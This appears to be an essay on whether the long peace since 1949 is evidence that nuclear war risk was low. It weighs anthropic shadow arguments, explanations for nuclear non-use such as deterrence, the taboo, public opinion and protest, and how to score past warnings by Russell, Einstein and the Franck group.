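The estimates so far treat 77 years without a nuclear war as evidence about the risk. Some people think this is a mistake, because a nuclear war that killed everyone would have left nobody to count the years. Anyone who looks back will therefore see no such war, however great the danger was. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013), an essay on mutually assured destruction, compares this to flipping a coin when a demon will kill everyone if it lands tails, so heads is the only result anyone can report.

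The long peace is the best evidence that the yearly risk of nuclear war was well below 5 percent. If survivors can't treat it as evidence, they can estimate the risk only from near misses and expert opinion, and the false alarm reading loses much of its support.

### The anthropic shadow

The anthropic shadow is the part of possible history that no one could observe because it would have left no observers. The name comes from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which is mainly about natural disasters. If a hundred-kilometre asteroid had struck the Earth in the last million years, there would be no geologists to find its crater. The paper therefore argues that the absence of such craters doesn't show that such asteroids are rare.

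They illustrate the effect with a supervolcano. Let P be the probability that it erupts in a given million years and Q the probability that humanity survives an eruption. There are survivors if the volcano doesn't erupt, which has probability 1 − P, or if it erupts and humanity survives, which has probability P × Q. Among histories with survivors, the share with an eruption is therefore PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this is 0.05 / 0.55, or 1 in 11. The true chance was 1 in 2, so survivors who relied on their own records would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

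This factor is larger for deadlier events and has no upper limit. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom had already looked for a way around the problem. They considered cosmic accidents that would destroy whole planets, and used the Earth's age as evidence instead of its survival. If such accidents were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded with 95 percent confidence that the typical time between accidents is at least 2.5 billion years.

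Ćirković and colleagues list nuclear war among the threats to human existence, but they don't apply their formula to it, and they note that deep history provides little evidence about dangers that people create. Turchin's *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022) does include nuclear war among the catastrophes that people may underestimate because of the anthropic shadow.

### Two questions that sound alike

In *Anthropics made easy?*, Armstrong asked seven people whether surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. It is, but five of the seven got this wrong. Armstrong thinks people confuse two probabilities. One is the probability that someone now discussing the Cold War survived it, which is 100 percent however dangerous it was. The other is the probability that the Cold War was fairly safe, given that people survived it. Survival was more likely if the Cold War was fairly safe, so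 survival must raise the second probability.

Surviving a danger raises people's estimate of their future safety only if they don't already know how great the danger was. *Datasets that change the odds you exist* describes dinner guests who have to play a game with a revolver. In one version, a guest who survives can work out that the revolver must be empty. In another, the guests know that every revolver has bullets in half of its chambers, so a survivor learns nothing about the next shot. Nobody knows how likely nuclear war was after 1949, so people in 2026 are more like the guest in the first version.

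### Thomas's argument

The philosopher Teruji Thomas goes further in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that the shadow doesn't bias estimates of risk at all. Life's long survival is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare. But given that life has survived, the number of such events in the record is evidence that the true rate is higher than the recorded one. Thomas accepts both points and argues that they cancel out, so the recorded rate is a fair estimate.

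The argument starts with an ordinary coin and changes one thing at a time:

1. Jacob flips a coin many times to find out how likely it is to land heads. The share of heads is a good estimate.
2. Jacob's dog sometimes barks at heads, but this time it never does. Its silence would suggest that there were few heads, but Jacob has already counted them, so it tells him nothing more about the coin.
3. Jill lives safely on Mars and studies eruptions on Earth. An eruption corresponds to heads and a fatal eruption to a bark. She too should trust the record.
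4. Jack lives on Earth and has the same record as Jill. He should reach the same conclusion.

The third step is open to doubt because fatal eruptions, unlike barks, change how many people ever exist. Thomas holds that people should normally match their beliefs to the known chances and ignore how an outcome would affect the size of the population. Thomas expects this view to be controversial but thinks it would be strange to need to know how many people a coin flip might create before saying that heads has a chance of one half.

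The fourth step deals with the original worry that Jack, unlike Jill, could not have discovered a fatal eruption in the Earth's past. Both know how many eruptions there were and that humanity survived them. The only relevant thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack, and this is no more likely at one eruption rate than at another. So it makes no difference to what he should infer from his evidence that he couldn't have had other evidence.

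People may find the worry convincing because learning from survival resembles a familiar mistake. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes will catch only big fish, so the catch is no evidence of how many small fish are in the pond. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Thomas thinks our existence is like the second net, because we are more likely to exist if fatal events are rare.

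A small example shows how the two effects cancel. Suppose humanity has lived through eleven periods with one eruption, and had a 1 in 10 chance of surviving each eruption. Compare a true rate of one eruption every two periods with one every eleven. At the higher rate, humanity had about a 1 in 700 chance of surviving all eleven periods. At the lower rate it had a 39 percent chance, so survival alone favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Among the histories with survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. Together, the two effects favour the lower rate by 72 to 1. One head in eleven coin flips would favour a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a 1 in 2 chance by exactly the same ratio.

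The factor of 5.5 is correct for predicting the record from the true rate. If Jack learned that the true rate was 1 in 2, he should expect to find eruptions in only about 1 period in 11. But Jack knows the record and wants to find the true rate. Thomas compares the mistake to ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a medical test.

Part of the 2010 paper supports Thomas. Its general model covers a series of possible disasters, each with a probability β of killing everyone. The likelihood is multiplied by (1 − β)<sup>k</sup>, where k is the number of disasters that people have survived. In this model, people who have survived many disasters should conclude that such disasters seldom kill everyone. By the same reasoning, fifteen near misses without a war count in favour of the safeguards.

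### From 82 percent to 50

Two hypotheses about the years from 1949 to 2026, treated as equally likely at the start, make the dispute easier to follow. If the risk was high, the chance of avoiding a nuclear war throughout the period was 20 percent, which means a yearly risk of about 2 percent. If the risk was low, the chance of avoiding one was 90 percent, which means a yearly risk of about 0.14 percent.

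Ordinary updating multiplies each starting probability by the chance of what happened. This gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for high risk and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for low risk. The total is 0.55, so the probability that the risk was low rises to 0.45 / 0.55, or 82 percent.

Now suppose that there are a great many histories like this one, perhaps on other planets, and that a nuclear war in any of them kills everyone there. If we count only the people alive at the end, all of them remember peace, whether the risk was high or low, because the histories with a war have no survivors. The chance of remembering peace is therefore 100 percent on both hypotheses. The calculation is 0.5 × 1 for each, so the probability of low risk stays at 50 percent.

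Whether this second calculation is legitimate depends on how people should reason about which observer they are. The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called a reference class, in whichever world is real. The self-indication assumption is that your existence is also evidence for worlds with more observers, in proportion to how many observers they contain.

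If there is only one history, both assumptions give 82 percent. Suppose there are two generations of equal size, one before 1949 and one at the end of the period, and the second exists only if there was no war. In a peaceful history, half of all people belong to the second generation. Under self-sampling, the chance of finding yourself in the second generation is 0.2 × ½ = 10 percent if the risk was high and 0.9 × ½ = 45 percent if it was low, which is the same ratio as in the ordinary calculation. The self-indication assumption favours low risk from the start, because more people exist if wars are rare, but it then treats finding yourself in the second generation as weaker evidence of low risk, and the two changes cancel out.

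Lukas Finnveden gave the best reply to Thomas, in an online discussion of the paper under *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024). He noted that the two assumptions no longer lead to the same probability if there are several inhabited planets. In the present example, with very many planets, the second generation makes up 0.2 / 1.2 = 17 percent of all people if the risk was high and 0.9 / 1.9 = 47 percent if it was low. Under self-sampling, the probability of low risk is then 74 percent instead of 82.

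Another participant, Trammell, replied that survival is still as strong evidence as it is in ordinary updating. The result is lower because the starting probability is lower. Under self-sampling, people in the first generation should already suspect that few others will come after them (the doomsday argument), so before the danger began they would have given low risk a probability of only 39 percent. Surviving the danger multiplies the odds of low risk by 4.5 (90 divided by 20), as in the ordinary calculation. Finnveden found this convincing.

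To get 50 percent, a person has to leave the first generation out of the reference class and count only people alive at the later date. Finnveden called this a wild choice and found no argument for it in the 2010 paper. Turchin similarly counts only "qualified observers", who in Turchin's view appeared about fifty years ago. Leaving out the people of 1949 seems arbitrary, because they could ask how likely a nuclear war was, and many did.

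Will Howard, who also took part in the discussion Rose started, tested this with a game. A player repeatedly draws a ball from a jar and is out if it is red. Players still in the game then choose between drawing once more and taking a fixed 10 percent risk of losing. They have never seen a red ball, so by ordinary updating they conclude that the jar is quite safe. Howard at first thought this would lead them to choose badly, but withdrew the objection after simulating the game. Ordinary updating gave the best strategy in the cases tried, because many more of the surviving players had a safe jar than a dangerous one.

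Thomas's conclusion therefore seems right, but the matter isn't settled, because philosophers disagree on how to reason about one's own existence. The nuclear case depends on this question less than one might expect.

### If a war leaves survivors

Even counting just the people alive in 2026 gives 50 percent only if a nuclear war kills everyone. Research on fallout and nuclear winter suggests that such a war would probably leave many survivors, who would know it had happened.

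Suppose a war leaves 60 percent of people alive. For every 100 histories with high risk, 20 are peaceful and 80 have a war. If each peaceful history contains one unit of population, the peaceful histories contain 20 units and those with a war contain 80 × 0.6 = 48. The share of people who see peace is 20 / 68, or 29 percent. With low risk, the peaceful histories contain 90 units and those with a war contain 10 × 0.6 = 6, so the share is 90 / 96, or 94 percent. The probability of low risk is then 94 / (94 + 29), or 76 percent.

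| Share of people alive after a war | Share who see peace if the risk was high | Share who see peace if the risk was low | Resulting probability of low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 15% | 63% | 98% | 61% |
| 60% | 29% | 94% | 76% |
| 95% | 21% | 90% | 81% |
| 100% | 20% | 90% | 82% |

If the risk was high and a war leaves 60 percent alive, most people should expect to find themselves living after a nuclear war. We don't, which is good evidence that the risk was lower. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* describes the same effect by saying that people who look back see too much peace, by a factor of today's population divided by what the population would have been after a war. With 60 percent alive, this factor is about 1.7. It would be smaller if the survivors' descendants had made up some of the loss by 2026, and larger if society had collapsed and the population had kept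 falling.

The 15 percent row roughly matches the 2022 famine estimate for a war between Russia and the United States. The 95 percent row is closer to a war fought with atomic bombs around 1950. The shadow over those early years is therefore very faint, so their peace counts almost fully as evidence against Urey's prediction.

The same correction applies to the yearly risks. On ordinary updating, the peace favours a risk of 0.1 percent a year over one of 5 percent by about 48 to 1. If we count only people alive now, the ratio falls to about 30 to 1 assuming a war leaves 60 percent alive, and to more than 8 to 1 assuming it leaves only 15 percent. Even on this view of anthropic reasoning, which few people defend, a yearly risk of 5 percent remains hard to believe.

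People who still distrust the record of peace can look for evidence that doesn't depend on it. Ćirković and colleagues think the bias is small for hazards that scientists can study in other ways, such as stars passing close to the solar system, which astronomers can count. The closest equivalent for nuclear war is technical and documentary evidence of how warning systems, safety switches and chains of command worked. A test showing that a switch fails one time in a hundred is just as informative to someone who thinks nothing can be learned from the peace.

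### Gaps in the record

Ordinary survivorship bias is a different problem, in which people study only the cases that passed through some filter. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) repeats the usual example of damaged aircraft. Engineers who examine only the planes that returned see the kinds of damage a plane can survive and learn little about the kinds that bring planes down.

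Thomas imagines a researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is almost no evidence about the diet, because the researcher could have found ten such people even if it was unhealthy. If the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100, the result would be impressive. The peace since 1949 is more like the second study, because Urey and others named the danger in advance and people then waited to see what happened.

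The list of near misses is more like the first study, because some incidents are still secret. No government could have hidden a nuclear war, so secrecy can't have changed the count of wars, but it may affect which kinds of near miss people know about. A navy can more easily admit that a captain calmed down than that a crew tried to fire and the torpedo failed. If governments have kept more of the second kind secret, the known cases make human judgement look more reliable than it was. Historians can reduce this bias without a theory of anthropic reasoning, by getting more files opened.

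## Why no nuclear war followed

The government files opened so far help explain why the peace lasted. Leaders may have feared retaliation or come to see nuclear weapons as forbidden. Protesters may have constrained leaders, or leaders may have been so unwilling to fight another great war that the bomb hardly mattered. Luck could have played a part alongside any of these.

There are two facts to explain, and an explanation of one may not explain the other. No nuclear power has attacked another with nuclear weapons, which is the war Einstein and Urey feared. And since 1945 no nuclear power has used nuclear weapons against a country without them, although several have fought such countries and some have lost.

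### Deterrence

Deterrence, as Brodie described it in 1946, works only if the victim still has weapons after an attack. In the 1950s most American bombers stood on a few dozen airfields, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in 1959 that a surprise attack might destroy them on the ground. Vulnerable weapons are dangerous even when nobody wants a war, because each side may win by firing first and may lose everything by waiting. Each therefore has a reason to fire if it merely suspects that the other is about to.

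A secure second-strike force is one that could survive any first strike and still do unacceptable damage. The United States began to build one in 1960, when it sent out its first ballistic-missile submarine, which carried sixteen nuclear missiles and could hide in the ocean for weeks. It put other missiles in underground concrete silos. The Soviet Union had a comparable force by the end of the decade. Such a force doesn't have to be large. If a first strike destroyed 95 percent of a thousand hydrogen bombs, fifty would remain, enough to hit the attacker's fifty largest cities. A government with a secure force also doesn't have to launch immediately when its radar shows something alarming.

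The best evidence for deterrence comes from the Cuban missile crisis. The United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, so a leader who cared only about winning might have attacked. On 21 October 1962, the day before Kennedy announced the blockade, General Maxwell Taylor told him that an air strike would destroy at best 90 percent of the known missiles in Cuba. Kennedy seems to have chosen a blockade partly because some missiles might survive a strike. This matches Brodie's prediction that a fair chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack.

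Deterrence is a weaker explanation for the years before August 1949, when no other country could have answered an American atomic attack in kind. The United States had military reasons for restraint, because it had few bombs and Soviet armies could have overrun western Europe. But American officials also considered whether the public would think a war was just. Schwartz (2024) quotes NSC-68, a secret policy paper from 1950, which predicted that many Americans would doubt that a nuclear war against the Soviet Union was just, and that a larger share of western Europeans would doubt it.

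Fear of retaliation is harder to credit for restraint in wars against countries without the bomb. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald points out in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) that neither Britain in the Falklands nor the Soviet Union in Afghanistan used nuclear weapons. In Vietnam the United States dropped as much explosive as dozens of Hiroshima bombs, yet accepted defeat without using nuclear weapons. The bomb also did not deter China from attacking American troops in Korea, or Argentina from attacking Britain. Their leaders may have been confident that nobody would use it on them, and fear of retaliation can't explain that confidence.

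If deterrence is nearly automatic, as Waltz believed, the scientists were wrong to think that armed sovereign states must eventually fight a nuclear war, and their alarm was largely unfounded. If deterrence depends on working submarines and sensible leaders every year, the risk continues. Deterrence also gives some support to the idea of a turning point, because governments chose to replace vulnerable bombers with forces that could survive an attack. But they later prepared to launch on warning, which gave up some of the time to decide that they had gained.

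### The non-use taboo

Tannenwald thinks that a norm against the first use of nuclear weapons has developed since 1945. She distinguishes this taboo from non-use itself. A government might refrain from using its bombs because it has too few or can't find a target. A taboo exists only if people believe that using them is wrong or simply isn't done, so she looks at what officials said to each other in private.

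In 1945 hardly any American officials saw a special problem with using the atomic bomb. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote later that it had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive, and the few doubters had to explain why the government should not use it. Five years later, during the Korean War, those who wanted to use it had to do more to justify their position. When Truman let slip in November 1950 that atomic weapons were under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. A State Department official warned that month that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning".

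Truman's military chiefs gave practical reasons against using the bomb in Korea. They had too few bombs to spare any from Europe, they saw few good targets, and a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. But Tannenwald noticed that officers who wanted to use the bomb tended to find good targets in Korea, while those who opposed it found none. Some of the practical reasons may really have been moral or political ones. Doubts about the bomb's usefulness may also have made it easy for officers to disapprove of it.

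By 1953 the United States had 1,187 nuclear weapons, so scarcity no longer explained why it didn't use them. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to end the stalemate in Korea, and their National Security Council discussed nuclear use seven times that spring. On 31 March they agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. Dulles admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". This is probably the best evidence that the taboo had some force, because the two men resented it and had no reason to exaggerate it in a secret meeting.

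It's unclear whether the taboo against using nuclear weapons would have held if the Korean War peace talks had failed. In May 1953 the US National Security Council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons the following year if they did. A few weeks later the Chinese accepted terms. Tannenwald concedes that the bomb went unused partly because China settled when it did, and says the taboo allowed time for a settlement by preventing a casual decision to use the bomb.

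The economist Thomas Schelling, who won the Nobel Prize for his work on conflict, contrasts two presidents in his prize lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005). In 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason why nuclear weapons shouldn't be used on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". In 1964 Lyndon Johnson said there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, and that no nation had used one for "19 peril-filled years". Schelling was struck that Johnson counted the years. Johnson was treating non-use as something valuable that the next user would destroy, so each further year gave leaders more reason not to use the bomb.

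Schelling thinks the rule is strong because it is simple. Everyone can recognise the line "no nuclear weapons", but a rule allowing "only small ones" would lead to arguments about how small. This is why some officials opposed even tiny nuclear weapons, and why energy experts in the 1970s dismissed a scheme to generate electricity by exploding small hydrogen bombs underground. He thinks the Soviet Union came to share the inhibition against using nuclear weapons. It officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft for conventional bombing, which would have been useless in a nuclear war.

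Schelling also compares the bomb with poison gas, which Eisenhower apparently never proposed to use as commander in Europe in the Second World War. The comparison is less reassuring than Schelling suggests, because in May 1953 Eisenhower's council was ready to break the taboos on both weapons at once. As Tannenwald describes the plan, American forces would first have driven Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions with mustard gas and then hit them with atomic bombs.

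The taboo explains little of the peace between the superpowers. NATO planned throughout the Cold War to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war in Europe, and Schelling himself credited the superpowers' restraint towards each other to the prospect of retaliation. The taboo mattered mainly in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. This favours a limited version of the claim that humanity survived a turning point, in which people turned a weapon that generals expected to treat as ordinary into one they hardly considered using. But Schelling did not think the achievement was safe. He asked whether the tradition would have recovered if Truman had used the bomb in Korea or Nixon in Vietnam, and answered that nobody knows.

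### Would the public object?

If ordinary people regard using nuclear weapons as unthinkable, they should oppose it even when it would help. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this on Americans with an imaginary news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory building a nuclear weapon. The government could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons, and the researchers varied the chance that each would succeed. When both had a 90 percent chance, about 19 percent of people preferred the nuclear attack. When the conventional chance fell to 45 percent, about half did. Those who still objected mostly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow against America. That fear is closer to Schelling's reasoning about non-use as a valuable tradition than to a feeling that nuclear use is unthinkable.

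Sagan and Valentino later wrote a harsher scenario, modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. The United States is fighting a ground war in Iran that it will win, but only after losing 20,000 more soldiers. It could end the war at once by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. In their 2017 article, about 56 percent of Americans preferred dropping the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 percent when it would kill two million.

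*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) repeats the experiment with 2,957 Americans, surveyed in the autumn of 2024, before the real war with Iran, and varies the expected number of American deaths. When the story gave no number, about one person in seven chose the bomb. At 100 deaths, more than a fifth did, even if the bomb would kill two million people. At 40,000 deaths, 50 percent chose the bomb if it would kill 100,000 and 36 percent if it would kill two million. These last two shares are lower than those from 2017, when the story had half as many American deaths, but the samples differ, so this isn't good evidence that Americans have become more reluctant.

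The researchers then let everyone choose between the ground war, the smaller bomb and the larger bomb. Among people who had previously seen only the larger bomb, support for using either bomb rose from 28 to 40 percent. One of these people called the smaller bomb "kind of like a bargain". A president's advisers could unintentionally produce the same effect by presenting a terrible option alongside a worse one.

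About 70 percent of all the answers in the 2026 article still favoured the ground war over using nuclear weapons. Answering a survey also has no consequences, and someone who chooses a nuclear strike in one might hesitate to order it. *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025) argues that ordinary polls record considered opinions in the abstract, while these scenarios provoke emotional reactions. A leader who was losing a war would probably react more like people responding to the scenarios.

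Public opinion matters even if the taboo only has to bind leaders, because leaders listen to the public. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports an experiment on British members of parliament and on British and American government employees. Participants were significantly more willing to approve a nuclear response to an Iranian chemical attack when they read that the public favoured one. In a scenario involving a North Korean nuclear strike, public support made only the British officials more willing to approve a nuclear response.

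Dulles worried mostly about opinion abroad, but the survey evidence on that is no more comforting. Schwartz ran survey experiments in the United States and India in which either the respondent's own country or a friendly one used the bomb. Support was no lower when a friendly country used it, and Lawfare reports that support ranged from 37 to 54 percent overall. None of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons. Dulles may have read the mood of 1953 correctly, and even if he didn't, his belief would still have restrained him.

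Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* finds that Russian support for using nuclear weapons against NATO did not change significantly after the invasion of Ukraine, despite threats from politicians and commentators. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, which discusses newer work by Sagan and Valentino, suggests that warnings about future consequences may sway Americans more than abstract moral claims do. Together, the experiments show that the public is averse to using nuclear weapons, but that this aversion weakens in a long and bloody war, when leaders would need it most.

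### The movement against the bomb

In his three-volume history *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, Lawrence Wittner argues that governments wanted to build, test and perhaps use nuclear weapons freely, and that a worldwide protest movement stopped them. In his account, protesters turned the public against the bomb, and leaders gave way because they would lose votes or allies if they defied the public.

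There is good documentary evidence that public opinion influenced policy on nuclear testing. When Teller pressed for more tests in 1958, Eisenhower replied that world opinion was in many ways more powerful than hydrogen bombs in forcing policies on the United States. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn for almost three years. Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev before the 1963 test ban treaty. Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner later gave much of the credit for the treaty to SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Linus Pauling.

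The case is weaker for war. Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) partly supports Wittner. She argues that protesters, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons created the taboo on nuclear use despite opposition from the American government, which voted against resolutions to outlaw it. The taboo wasn't inevitable, since in 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected the whole world to accept the use of nuclear weapons. Tannenwald adds that the superpower stalemate contributed only in the 1960s, after the taboo had begun to form.

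The dates fit Wittner's argument poorly, however. Dulles complained about world opinion in March 1953, three years after the American scientists' movement had collapsed and four years before SANE was founded. Campaigns were active abroad, including the communist-led Stockholm Appeal of 1950, which claimed hundreds of millions of signatures. But people in Asia and Europe had also seen pictures of Hiroshima, and may have found the bomb horrifying without any campaign. American protest faded again after 1963, yet Johnson and Nixon did not use the bomb in Vietnam.

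Graham's work on American surveys helps to separate the two steps in Wittner's argument. He finds that public opinion moves arms control policy, but only when support is high. Support below 50 percent rarely matters. A popular president can defy a majority of 50 to 59 percent at some political risk, while a majority of 60 percent or more usually prevails, even against powerful government departments. In 1958 Eisenhower guessed that half of Americans opposed his reliance on nuclear weapons, which was not enough to bind him on Graham's scale. Graham also finds that public opinion changes mostly in response to events in the news, and that politically active people have little influence on it. If so, Castle Bravo may have done more than any organisation to turn Americans against testing.

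Wittner's explanation also works well only for the West. Soviet citizens could not organise freely against their government's bombs, so something else must explain most of the Soviet restraint. If he were right about war as well as testing, his account would be the strongest support for the claim that humanity survived a turning point, because the people who heard the warnings would themselves have removed the danger.

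### Mueller's case that the bomb hardly mattered

In his 1988 article *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, the American political scientist John Mueller argued that the great powers would have avoided a third world war even without nuclear weapons. The Second World War had killed more than 50 million people, only a small fraction of them with atomic bombs, and nobody in power wanted to repeat it. Both superpowers had come out of it with most of what they wanted. Soviet leaders hoped to spread communism through revolutions rather than by invading the United States, and they had seen how many tanks and aircraft American factories could produce. Mueller compared conventional war to a jump from the fifth floor and nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth, which is worse, though sensible people would avoid both.

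In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), Mueller added that officials and campaigners have exaggerated nuclear dangers since 1945. This is the purest version of the view that the alarm was false. Stalin's caution before 1949, when the Soviet Union had no bomb and the United States had very few, gives it some support. Stalin blockaded Berlin in 1948 but did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied it.

One objection to Mueller is that the First World War was also a catastrophe that few people wanted to repeat, yet the peace after it lasted only twenty-one years. He replies that the Second World War would not have happened without Hitler. If so, continued peace depends on no similar leader coming to power. The political scientist Robert Jervis raised another objection in 1988. A leader can hope to win a conventional war quickly and with few losses, as Hitler did in France, and can stop if it goes badly.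 In a nuclear war both sides could lose their cities within hours, so it is much harder to be optimistic about one.

Mueller's argument also covers only wars that somebody chooses. A captain who believes that war has already begun, as Savitsky may have on B-59, could start one without wanting to. Nuclear missiles brought Kennedy and Khrushchev close to war in October 1962, so the bomb caused the crisis as well as giving them a reason to end it peacefully. Mueller is probably right that a deliberate Soviet invasion of western Europe was never very likely, which makes Urey's certainty about war even harder to defend. But Mueller has not shown that the chance of an unintended war was small.

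### Several causes at once

These explanations are compatible, and a restraint can matter even if the peace would probably have lasted without it. If three independent restraints each have an 80 percent chance of being enough on their own to stop a leader who is tempted to use the bomb, all three will fail together less than 1 percent of the time. Removing one raises the chance of use to 4 percent, which makes little difference on any single occasion. Over fifteen such occasions, though, it lowers the chance of avoiding nuclear use from 89 percent to 54 percent.

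The restraints on nuclear use, like the safety devices at Goldsboro, were not independent of each other. The officers in Korea who disliked the bomb also thought it wouldn't work, and a leader desperate enough to ignore world opinion may also be desperate enough to risk retaliation. This makes it very hard to say how much each restraint helped prevent nuclear war.

The fact that a campaign followed a real danger does not prove that people overcame it. A leader must have been seriously considering something dangerous, somebody's action must have reached that leader, and the leader must have decided differently because of it. Attlee's flight to Washington in 1950 probably did not change Truman's mind. Dean Rusk, then an American diplomat, recalled that Truman never spent an instant thinking about an all-out atomic war on Chinese cities. In 1953 Eisenhower was seriously considering using the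 bomb in Korea and knew what the world thought of it, but the truce came before he had to choose.

The 1958 halt in testing meets all three conditions fairly well, but it was a decision about fallout, not war. In October 1962 the danger of war was real, and fear of retaliation affected Kennedy's choices. That fear depended on knowing what hydrogen bombs would do to American cities, which the scientists had been telling the public for years. But Kennedy could learn the same thing from his generals and from test results, and he would very likely have been just as afraid if Einstein and Russell had kept quiet.

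## How to score a warning of a catastrophe that did not come

Einstein and Russell could have been right about the danger even if no leader ever acted differently because of them. Mueller (2018) thinks they were wrong, along with most of the people who have given such warnings since. *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* reviews decades of predicted disasters that never happened and concludes, "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated." But these people made different kinds of claim, and the long peace is strong evidence against some of their warnings but hardly any evidence against others.

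### Four kinds of warning

A dated forecast claims that something will happen by a certain time, and it fails if that time passes first. In 1960 presidential candidate John F. Kennedy said that "ten, 15, or 20" countries might have a nuclear capability by the 1964 election. By November 1964 five countries had tested a bomb. Kennedy's "might" softens the claim, and "capability" is vague, but he clearly expected far more than five.

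A single event can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast was 0 or 100 percent. Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban crisis had between a one in three and a one in two chance of ending in war is therefore compatible with peace. Judging such an estimate requires looking at the same person's other forecasts or at separate evidence about the odds.

A conditional warning describes what will happen unless people act. It can be tested only if they don't act and the warning includes a date. Russell ended his "Man's Peril" broadcast of December 1954 by telling listeners that if they could not remember their humanity and forget the rest, nothing lay ahead but universal death. He gave no date, so no number of peaceful years could prove him wrong. He wanted to alarm people rather than give them an estimate. According to McMaster University's *Man's Peril*, he was looking for a way to make the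 world understand the dangers "into which it was running blindly, head-on".

Seven months later, the manifesto that Russell and Einstein signed ended in nearly the same words, but with "the risk of universal death". That made it a call to act on a chance. Anyone who makes such a call is claiming that a disaster is likely enough, and bad enough, to justify what it would take to prevent it. The chance may be small. A 1 percent chance of a war that kills a billion people amounts to ten million deaths in expectation, yet 99 times out of 100 there will be no war, as the person who gave the warning expected. To fault the warning, a critic would need evidence that the chance was far lower, that the war would have killed far fewer people, or that the proposed action would have done too little good to be worth taking. By this standard, physicists were right to check before the Trinity test that it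 would not ignite the atmosphere, even though there was never any danger of that.

Campaigners have a motive to mix up saying that a catastrophe will happen with saying that it might, because certainty is more persuasive but a claim about risk is easier to defend afterwards. It therefore seems fair to score the words they used at the time and ignore what they later said they had meant.

### The Franck group and Russell in 1945

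In June 1945, Franck, Hughes and colleagues estimated in *The Franck Report* that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the United States' head start once it had revealed the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. Their forecast was the best of the well-known ones from the period. Groves, Brodie, and Seitz and Bethe had all expected a longer delay.

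When Russell praised the forecast in 1961, he stopped quoting halfway through the sentence. The rest predicted that other nations would take eight or ten years to draw even with the United States. In 1955 the United States still had about twelve times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, so the forecast was badly wrong on numbers. But the forecast was about right if drawing even meant mastering the same technology, since the Soviet Union had a comparable hydrogen bomb by then.

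The original typescript also contains a mistake that most readers have never seen. Franck and his colleagues wrote that "ten years hence" a bomb might have the effect of 20,000 tons of TNT. The Trinity test released about that much energy five weeks later. The version edited for publication, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), omits "ten years hence" and begins the passage with "At present". Anyone who scores the published text will therefore slightly overrate the group's judgement of the technology.

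Franck's group was less successful at predicting politics. It correctly warned that an arms race was certain without effective international control. There was no such control, and a race followed. But the group also said the race would likely lead to war, and it felt certain that Americans, once they knew what the bomb could do, would support every attempt to make its use impossible. A year later most Americans knew what it could do, and many opposed giving the United Nations control of it.

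In August 1945, Russell predicted fairly well what governments would do. He assumed that Russia and the British Empire would soon start making bombs. The Soviet Union was already working on one and sped up after the Potsdam conference that summer, and the British cabinet secretly approved a bomb in January 1947. He also predicted that neither America nor Russia would agree to pool its armaments. This was mostly right, although the United States offered in the Baruch Plan to hand atomic energy over to a world authority, on terms that the Soviet Union was very unlikely to accept. He was wrong to think that nations would probably fight for uranium as they had for oil.

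### Russell's three possibilities

Russell's 1950 essay "The Future of Mankind" opens by predicting that, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen before the end of the century. Human life would end, perhaps along with all other life on the planet; the population would fall catastrophically and the survivors would return to barbarism; or a single government would unite the world and hold a monopoly of all the major weapons. None of the three had happened by the end of the century.

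Russell's exception for something unforeseeable could excuse almost any failure, since whatever made the forecast fail could be called unforeseeable. It doesn't excuse this one, because the outcome was a long armed peace between states that could destroy each other, and Brodie had described in 1946 how that might work. UnHerd (2021), a British website, makes a similar point when it lists "People tend to muddle through" among ten possible reasons for Russell's mistake and asks whether that was really unforeseeable in 1950.

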